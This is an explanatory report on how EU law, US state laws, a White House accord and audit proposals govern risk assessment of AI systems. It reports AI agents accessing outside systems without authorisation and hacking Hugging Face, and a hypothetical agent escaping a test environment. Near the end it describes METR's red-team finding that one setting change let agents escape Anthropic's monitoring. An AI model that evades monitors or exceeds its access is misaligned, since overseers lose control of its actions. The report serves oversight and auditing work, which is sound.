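Developer A's one-page checklist would not be enough, because it leaves out harms to applicants. A developer must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds defined in advance. Developer B therefore could not lower its limit from 0.8 to 0.6 after seeing a bad result for disabled applicants, though it could choose 0.6 at the start. A regulator could object to that choice, because thresholds must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the Act does not specify a number.

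The same problem affects the final decision. The remaining risk must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable", and Article 9 does not specify who judges or by what criteria. It does require a judgement on each hazard and on the system as a whole, which is a useful safeguard. Suppose a ranking tool has three independent faults, each of which wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants. A maker might accept each one, but together they reject:

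1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

That is about 590 of every 10,000 qualified applicants, which the maker might find harder to defend.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the maker can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If every large employer in a town bought the same hiring tool, an applicant it scored poorly might find no work there. The maker could argue that this risk comes from its customers' choices and leave it out of the assessment.

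### Assessing the impact on fundamental rights

Article 27 applies to "deployers", the organisations that use an AI system. Public bodies and private providers of public services must carry out an assessment for most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act. So must banks that use AI to score people's credit and insurers that use it to price life or health cover. A city council that used an AI tool to rank job applicants would need an assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same tool generally would not.

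The text of the article, reproduced in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires six things:

- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

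The deployer must carry out the assessment before first using the system and update it when the details change. It then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI products. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the maker, so many councils could reuse one maker's weak assessment.

These headings would prevent a council from leaving applicants out of its assessment altogether. But the council could write that the tool "may disadvantage some disabled applicants" without measuring how many, because the article requires neither a test nor a limit.

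Deployers are supposed to submit their answers to the authority on an official template, which is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026) invites comments until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version. The Commission also wants deployers to try the draft on their own systems, which should show whether different organisations understand the questions in the same way.

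*Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview-based report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), found that many organisations that build or use high-risk AI don't know how to assess risks to rights systematically. Several unofficial methods are available. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and mainly addresses public authorities. Mantelero's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (2026) advises EU-funded researchers and carries a notice that its advice is not official EU guidance. Until the template is final, a council that announces a "fundamental rights impact assessment" should name the method it used.

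### Who checks the system

A conformity assessment under Article 43 is the process of demonstrating that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including those of Article 9. For many systems, the maker does this itself.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Tools for hiring, exam scoring, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The maker |
| Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people in a crowd | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
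| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's law requires, often a notified body |

The maker of the ranking tool would check its own documents and procedures, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. The mark would therefore not be proof of an outside audit.

Harmonised standards can improve assessments, but they can also reduce outside scrutiny. If the quality management standard is still the only harmonised standard when the duties begin, makers of biometric systems will need a notified body to assess their systems. Once the other standards exist, those makers can assess their own systems. The standards would then have to be precise enough to replace an outside assessor's judgement.

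The amendment makes assessment more independent for a small group of systems. The Commission's AI Office will be responsible for the outside assessment of some biometric systems, such as those built on the maker's own general-purpose model. It will give the work to a notified body acting on the Commission's behalf, and can take it back if the body does it badly. The maker still pays, but the arrangement prevents it from shopping for a lenient assessor, which was one of the problems in Gujarat.

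Makers need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition leaves out changes that the maker planned for in the original assessment, unless they alter the system's purpose. A maker that planned monthly retraining could therefore sell many versions under one assessment, although each would still have to meet the Act's requirements.

### What a maker can claim before the duties begin

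The duties for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment delayed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm COBALT, and its stated reasons are late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The delay spares companies the expense of complying with requirements that nobody had yet explained in detail, but the people affected by their systems must wait longer for protection.

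Until then, the maker of a ranking tool can truthfully say "We comply with the EU AI Act" without having assessed any risks, as long as it obeys the parts that already apply, such as the ban on inferring workers' emotions. An employer would learn nothing from that claim about whether the tool is fair. A maker that has voluntarily followed Article 9 could say so and give its thresholds and results.

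The high-risk rules will not apply to a tool first sold before 2 December 2027 unless its design later changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that the maker can keep selling copies of the same model under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030, but a tool that only private employers use has no final deadline. An employer buying software in 2029 should therefore ask when its maker first sold it.

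### The Code of Practice for the largest models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means those trained with the most computing power. Their developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks and test the models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols exist. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a more detailed procedure to follow:

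1. Identify the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for others.
2. Analyse each risk by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating its probability and severity.
3. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria written in advance and leaving a safety margin. The criteria normally consist of measurable levels of capability.
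4. If the risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and assess it again before going ahead.

The Code is stricter than most of the voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored. For example, it requires developers to search for unlisted risks. It also addresses half-hearted testing by requiring testers to try to get as much out of the model as a realistic attacker could. But developers still write their own acceptance criteria, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models.

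The developer sends the results to the AI Office in a Safety and Security Model Report. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer normally submits the report by the time the model goes on the market, but can sometimes send an interim version and finish the full report within 15 business days. The developer must update the report if something undermines the report's reasoning.

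Developers must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one already assessed under the Code. A smaller version of an existing model could qualify, but a new model that scores higher on the relevant tests would not. The second is for a developer that searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty. Assessors are scarce, so developers could use this exception often, and readers of a model report should check how hard the developer searched.

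The signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Article 55 binds all of these companies, but one that doesn't follow the Code has to show the Commission another way of complying. Signing has less legal value than following a harmonised standard, because the Code gives no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

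Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require changes or have the model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion, far more than a thorough assessment would cost.

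In the first known requests, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and how they had changed their risk assessments in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises an open letter from civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify test results and figures for computing power. The Commission has the legal power to do much of this, so it mainly needs staff and equipment.

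### Turning a broad duty into a checklist

Commitment 8 of the Code requires developers to define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, give those people adequate resources and promote a healthy risk culture. This duty is so broad that a company could claim to meet it with almost any organisation chart. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) makes the part about responsibilities easier to check.

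The Code names four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the process is adequate. Developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate these responsibilities. The report analyses the wording and purpose of the commitment, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns the first measure into a detailed checklist. A reviewer with a checklist could mark an answer like Google DeepMind's unnamed "appropriate governance function" as incomplete without knowing anything about AI.

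This took legal and practical analysis rather than a scientific advance, and the Commission could do the same for other commitments. Risk culture would be harder, because a company can document a training course much more easily than a willingness to listen to bad news. A checklist for responsibilities can show who accepted a risk, but not whether that person was right to accept it.

### The Council of Europe's method

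The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a method called HUDERIA in November 2024 to support its convention on AI. Parties to the convention must have some way of assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but they don't have to use HUDERIA.

The method has four parts. The assessor examines the system's context to find what could go wrong, consults the people it may affect, rates the risks and draws up a plan to reduce them. The ratings cover how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect, how far it could be undone and how likely it is. Missing one interview might be a moderate harm, but the council's ranking tool could do this to many applicants, and those who never learn why they were rejected can't easily undo the harm.

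Councils would get a more thorough assessment from HUDERIA than from the six headings of Article 27, mainly because applicants would have a say in which harms count. But nobody can fail HUDERIA because it sets no limit on harm, and two careful assessors could give the same tool different ratings.

### How many of the seven questions the rules answer

The table compares the rules with the seven things a reader has to know about an assessment.

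| | Makers' duties (Articles 9 and 43) | Rights assessment (Article 27) | Code of Practice | HUDERIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Named system; new check after substantial changes | The deployer's particular use | Named model; report updated | System in its context; repeated reviews |
| Harms and people | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Harms to the groups affected | Four compulsory risks, plus others found | Human rights, democracy, rule of law |
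| Criteria and thresholds | Chosen in advance by the maker | None | Chosen in advance by the developer | Rating factors, no limit |
| Methods | Testing required; method open | Questionnaire, still a draft | Tests and risk estimates; details open | Four-part process |
| Evidence and access | Technical file for authorities | Partly the maker's information | Test results; access for evaluators | Consultation; other evidence open |
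| Who assessed, who paid | Usually the maker | The deployer | The developer, usually with outsiders | Left open |
| Findings and publication | Instructions for use | Results to the authority; some summaries | Full report to the AI Office; some summaries | Left open |

European law is strongest on harms. A developer that assessed only its own legal exposure would breach every binding assessment duty that applied to it. The law is weakest on thresholds, which it either doesn't require or leaves the organisation doing the assessment to set.

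### What the public will be able to see

Regulators receive the fullest documents, but makers of most listed high-risk systems must also register the systems in a public EU database and include the instructions for use. Those instructions must give the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. An applicant could look up a ranking tool there, but would find its results for disabled people only if the maker considered it appropriate to include them.

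Public authorities must also register a summary of their rights assessments. Banks and insurers must do the same assessment but don't have to publish a summary. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, so a rejected applicant can complain to them even if she can't see the file herself.

A maker can sometimes exempt its system from the high-risk duties by concluding that it poses no significant risk, even though its use is on the Act's list. Under the amendment, the maker still has to register the system but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Regulators can ask for the full reasoning but researchers can't, so researchers will find it harder to spot makers that exempt themselves too readily. Wright and colleagues had a similar problem in New York, where they could not tell which employers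 were covered. A tool that ranks individual applicants should not qualify for this exemption, because the Act always treats profiling of people in a listed use as high-risk.

Under the Code, developers publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive material. It will therefore mostly be up to the AI Office to find faults in European model reports comparable to the made-up scores that outsiders found in New York's bias audits.

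## What do US laws and the White House accord require?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. The binding rules on assessing the most capable models come from California, New York and Illinois, and only Illinois requires an outside audit. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord promising the White House that they will hire external auditors.

### California's disclosure law

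California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier developer is one that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million:

- They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company sets danger thresholds, tests models against them, chooses safeguards and uses outside assessors.
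- With each new or substantially modified model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models.
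- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they follow their framework.

California law now requires large developers to publish a risk summary when they release a new frontier model. This requirement was not in force when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card in 2025.

SB 53 also gives developers a common definition of the catastrophic risks they have to consider. These are foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control. These thresholds are far lower than OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm, which a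 cyberattack that killed 500 people and caused $50 billion in damage would not meet.

The definition also partly settles the argument about baselines. Developers can leave out the risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere, such as through a search engine, but only if the other source is not a general-purpose AI model, such as a competitor's chatbot.

The published summaries can still contain little detail. A developer could arguably disclose the extent of outside involvement by writing "One outside firm tested the model for biological risks", or by saying there was none. The law does not require developers to say who paid the firm, how much access it had or whether it could publish its findings. Developers may also redact trade secrets and sensitive security information, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as security allows. They must also keep the full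 text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

### What the ban on misleading statements can reach

It would be a clear violation for a developer to announce that its new model "stayed below our danger threshold" when the model had exceeded it. A true but uninformative claim would be much harder to punish, as it is under the law on deceptive advertising. SB 53 also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer's staff spent an afternoon discussing a model and honestly concluded that it was safe, the developer could try to use this exemption to defend the statement "we assessed catastrophic risk".

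The penalties are small for companies of this size. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Cooley's comparison of the two states, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A California State Assembly analysis of the amendments shows that an earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million. The EU's maximum for a company with $40 billion in revenue is 1,200 times SB 53's current maximum.

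If a thorough assessment cost $5 million more than a superficial one, a developer could do the superficial one, describe it as thorough, pay the maximum fine for one violation and still save $4 million. Several violations, a lawsuit or bad publicity could easily cost more than that. California also protects employees who report violations, which matters because outsiders would rarely discover that an assessment was superficial.

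### Trusting companies, then checking

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report whose lead writer was Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims. The resulting evidence should help legislators write better rules later. This approach may be wiser than setting detailed rules now or waiting for a disaster.

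One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Their experience is useful, but these employers have a stake in how California applies the law.

The report discusses three early choices that will affect how much the public learns, including which companies to cover. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model as capable as its larger rivals' but would have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses, and not a summary of its risk assessments. A lower revenue threshold would require it to publish that summary too, but would also mean more paperwork for small companies.

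SB 53 also lets developers choose how detailed their frameworks are. Because developers must comply with what they publish, precise promises carry a legal risk. A company that promises "two outside teams will each test every model for 200 hours" breaks the law if one team stops after 150, whereas a promise to "involve outside experts where appropriate" is hard to break. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove promises that readers could check. A company that weakens its framework must still publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

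The state also has to decide how to sort incident reports, and it may not receive the most informative ones. Late amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. A loss of control, for instance, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was physically hurt, so developers could be free not to report an incident like that unless it also fit another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

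SB 53 has more detailed provisions for trusting developers' claims than for verifying them. California's expert group had recommended third-party audits, but neither California nor New York included them in its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### New York dropped its audit and Illinois requires one

New York came close to requiring audits. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, and to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul signed on condition that legislators amend the law. In her memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without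 adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

That was a reasonable complaint, since auditors without specific criteria have to invent their own, as some did under New York City's hiring law. But the legislators could have specified the criteria. Instead, the amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, removed the audit and the prohibition and copied most of its requirements from California. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

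| | California, SB 53 | New York, amended RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year, by an independent third party |

New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeat violation can cost $3 million. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules, and Cooley notes that the office may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". It could use this power to make developers state how many attempts each test allowed and which version they tested. California's agency has no similar power. But New York removed the original act's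 whistleblower protections.

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Illinois passed in 2026, requires annual independent audits and includes rules on auditor access, record retention and publication of results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill.

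How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend on their criteria. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help make biological weapons, but sets no limit on the result. An auditor who checks only whether the company followed its framework would confirm that the test took place, even if the result was alarming. An auditor who also judged whether the framework was adequate would need a standard for that, and no US state has published one. Checking only for compliance is still useful, because a developer that skipped its promised tests would have to explain why.

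California and Virginia are focusing on auditors instead. The Transparency Coalition describes two complementary California measures from 2026. SB 813 calls for a state agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for organisations that verify AI developers' compliance. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bars anyone not listed from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A register would identify auditors to buyers, but it won't show that they are competent until California has standards that an applicant can fail.

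### Rules for everyday decisions

SB 53 and its counterparts deal only with catastrophes, so they place no requirements on the maker of an applicant-ranking tool. Separate California rules may apply to employers that use the tool. Since 1 January 2026, regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency have required many businesses to assess the risks before they let automated technology make significant decisions about people, including hiring decisions. The assessment must cover the purpose, the personal data, the benefits, the harms to the people affected and the safeguards. An employer could not meet this requirement with a page like Developer A's, which listed only risks to the company itself.

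Employers routinely send the agency only basic facts about these assessments, such as how many they completed. An executive also attests under penalty of perjury that the business carried them out. The first attestations, covering 2026 and 2027, are due by 1 April 2028. California has in effect created an official assessment claim. The perjury penalty discourages false claims, but an executive could truthfully attest to a weak assessment because the regulations set no limit on unfairness. The agency and the state's attorney general can find weak assessments by demanding the full documents, but job applicants can't.

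The rule on automated decisions has a gap like the one in New York City's law. It covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so an employer whose recruiters genuinely review the rankings may not need an assessment under it.

Colorado planned to go further with a 2024 law that would have required impact assessments from businesses that use AI for important decisions. Legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, due to apply from January 2027, drops the impact assessments and relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review.

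### The White House accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. (The White House now lists SpaceX instead of xAI.) The accord sets out four layers of control, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
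2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company deals with the problems.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and reaches another company's computers. The controls in the first layer should detect and stop it. If they don't detect it, the internal team should notice, and if the team misses it too, the auditor might find the fault by staging a similar escape. The board committee would then ask why two layers had failed. The example is realistic, since Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models accessed outside systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their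 own.

The fourth layer may be the most valuable. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better tests don't help if managers ignore the results, but a committee that hears directly from the safety team at least has the authority to overrule those managers.

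The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work on standards, and the text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

### Auditors first, standards later

The accord originally had no deadlines. A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On 3 December it met the six signatories and agreed on dates, which appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

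| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Companies therefore have to hire their auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply. This gives auditors time to learn how a company works, and an auditor who sees the standards in draft can point out requirements that nobody could test. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later judge its own work. Companies could avoid this by having one firm advise on the standards and another do the audit.

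The standards are "internal", so each company can write its own. One company might require an alarm whenever an agent contacts an outside computer, and another might require staff to review a sample of logs once a month. Auditors could give both a clean report, even though the second could miss an intrusion for weeks.

Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. On 1 January 2027, a signatory could truthfully announce that it had "hired an independent auditor to monitor model safety" before the auditor had examined anything. The published commitments also set no date for releasing results. A Reuters report carried by the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, which is an even weaker commitment.

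### Who counts as independent?

The accord doesn't define a qualified auditor or an independent one. Avani Desai criticised this in Fortune (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*), arguing that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. In one of her examples, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, tests the controls and issues a favourable report. If the evaluator also helped design those controls, its objectivity is doubtful. If the main risks fall outside the scope, customers may mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system.

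Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, and would probably gain if the government required assessors to be accredited. Desai's factual criticism is still correct. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of assessors' work, which resemble the rules other industries adopted after audit failures.

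The White House could have used the definition in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations endorsed eleven days before the signing. Under these conditions, AI companies may not own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its methods, findings and access. A signatory could adopt these conditions in its contract with its auditor without waiting for the government.

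A strict definition would not solve the measurement problem. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls reliable tests "notoriously difficult" to construct. The accord's auditors have a somewhat easier job than assessors of overall risk. They mainly have to establish whether a company's controls work, which they can do without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

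### Can the companies police themselves?

The administration's case rests partly on expertise. Trump told reporters that it is very hard to send outsiders into such complex models, and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He also expects law enforcement agencies to catch those who misuse AI. Vice President JD Vance preferred working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, a presidential adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

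Speed is probably the better argument for the accord. If the signatories keep to their timetable, they will have external auditors about three months after signing. The EU's first harmonised standard for AI took more than five years, and New York's legislators removed their audit requirement before it could take effect. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and a detailed statute could easily become obsolete too. But the signatories reached agreement quickly partly because the accord left out the hard questions, such as what the auditors should look for.

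Critics think voluntary promises can't overcome competition. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers, because the public suffers the consequences of their unsafe decisions. Two signatories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, were also cautious, describing the accord as a start.

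The evidence so far supports the critics who doubt that such promises last. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had already weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Gujarat's polluters also chose and paid their auditors, who produced false readings despite strict written rules. The accord, by contrast, has hardly any written rules. None of this proves that the accord will fail. Six large companies now face public deadlines, and journalists will be able to see in January which of them named an auditor, if the companies disclose it.

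State law also gives the accord some indirect force. A frontier developer that falsely claimed to have passed an outside audit of its controls against catastrophic risk could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, even though the law doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. The ban would deter companies from inventing audits, but it would do much less about a real audit with a narrow scope, as long as the company described the scope accurately.

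### Federal testing and the future of state law

The federal government also tests models itself. In June 2026 Trump asked companies in an executive order to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). He also told agencies to develop benchmarks for models' hacking abilities. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier version of the order allowed 90 days for the review. The shorter period delays releases less but gives testers less time to find what a model can do.

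Participation in the government's testing is voluntary, and the order creates no licence or approval, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. A developer could submit a model, receive worrying results and release it anyway. It could then truthfully say that "the US government tested this model before release", which many customers would take to mean that the model had passed. Customers couldn't check what the tests covered, because the government has not published its testing framework.

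The independence of federal testers is also in doubt. The government's centre for AI testing and standards is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone has altered a test result, but a White House that has promised not to "stifle" AI might not welcome an unfavourable one. The centre's findings would be more credible if it published them on a schedule that politicians could not change.

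Congress could replace this patchwork with a national rule. The draft Great American AI Act provides for independent verification, but Duball says Congress is at an impasse, and Trump opposes federal AI legislation of the kind critics want. The White House has also urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without setting equivalent duties, developers would no longer have to publish risk summaries under SB 53 or undergo audits in Illinois, and a false statement about an audit under the accord would no longer violate California's ban.

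## What could auditors, researchers and civil society supply?

Neither Illinois's audit requirement nor the White House accord comes with a standard for judging whether safeguards are good enough. Auditors, researchers and campaigners have drafted some of what is missing.

### How much confidence an audit supports

An audit that takes three weeks and one that takes three years can both end with "we found no serious problems". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell them apart. At higher levels, auditors see more for themselves and rely less on what the company tells them. Financial auditors similarly distinguish "limited" from "reasonable" assurance.

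Suppose a developer says, "Our safeguards block help with biological weapons." The table shows what auditors could do with that claim at each level. The costs are the paper's very uncertain estimates, and the conclusions are illustrative.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they could conclude | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Remote access to several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | "In three weeks we found no way past the safeguards" | A cleverer attack, or a false statement by the company |
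| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | "The public model has the safeguards we tested, and the company reported its own tests fairly" | Problems in systems they did not sample |
| AAL-3 | Years; several million dollars a year | All models and relevant records, with continuous monitoring | "No major version of the model lacks these safeguards" | Elaborate deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
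| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections by several teams | "The claim holds even if the company is trying to deceive us" | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Auditors need to be able to switch the filters off. If the model gives no useful help even without them, the test shows nothing about the safeguards. If it helps without them and refuses with them, the safeguards work against at least the attacks the auditors tried.

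A clean result can still be weak evidence. If the safeguards fail on one attempt in 200, testers who make 300 independent attempts have this chance of seeing no failure at all:

0.995³⁰⁰ = 22%

An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts against the same safeguards has a 99% chance of getting through at least once.

An AAL-2 audit would expose two of the ways a company can make an assessment claim meaningless. Auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to find out whether it published only the favourable results. They also check that the model they are testing is the one customers use.

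An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions warrant, not how safe the product is. An audit at a high level could still conclude that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Companies may be tempted to advertise "AAL-2" as if it were a safety grade, so readers need the auditor's conclusion as well as the level.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Expense is a poor reason to avoid AAL-2, since a $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in revenue only 0.2% of it. The shortage of qualified auditors is a better reason. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could gain work from the scheme.

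The paper also proposes that an audit's findings lapse once their assumptions stop holding, for example when the developer changes its safety filters. That would stop companies from quoting old results for new models. But the people running the scheme would first have to agree on which changes are large enough to matter, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this.

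### Assessors inside the company

Outsiders who test a model over the internet can't see how its developer uses it internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), proposes that developers give independent assessors roughly the access that employees doing similar work have, usually in the company's offices. US regulators already station inspectors permanently in slaughterhouses, nuclear plants and the largest banks.

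METR tried this first, in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system monitored only traffic with a particular label, and changing one setting removed the label, so an agent could have escaped monitoring altogether. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

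Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and its assessors have to settle. The table compares their recommendations with METR's early work at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Question | METR's early work | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Part of Anthropic's monitoring; one incident at OpenAI | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
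| How do they gather information? | At OpenAI, transcripts and questions to the company, but no chance to query the model involved | Systems, staff and documents, on a par with employees doing similar work |
| How long do they stay? | Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | Once, or after an incident | All the time, with extra work after serious incidents or major changes |
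| On what terms? | OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Access, independence, security and legal protection agreed in advance |
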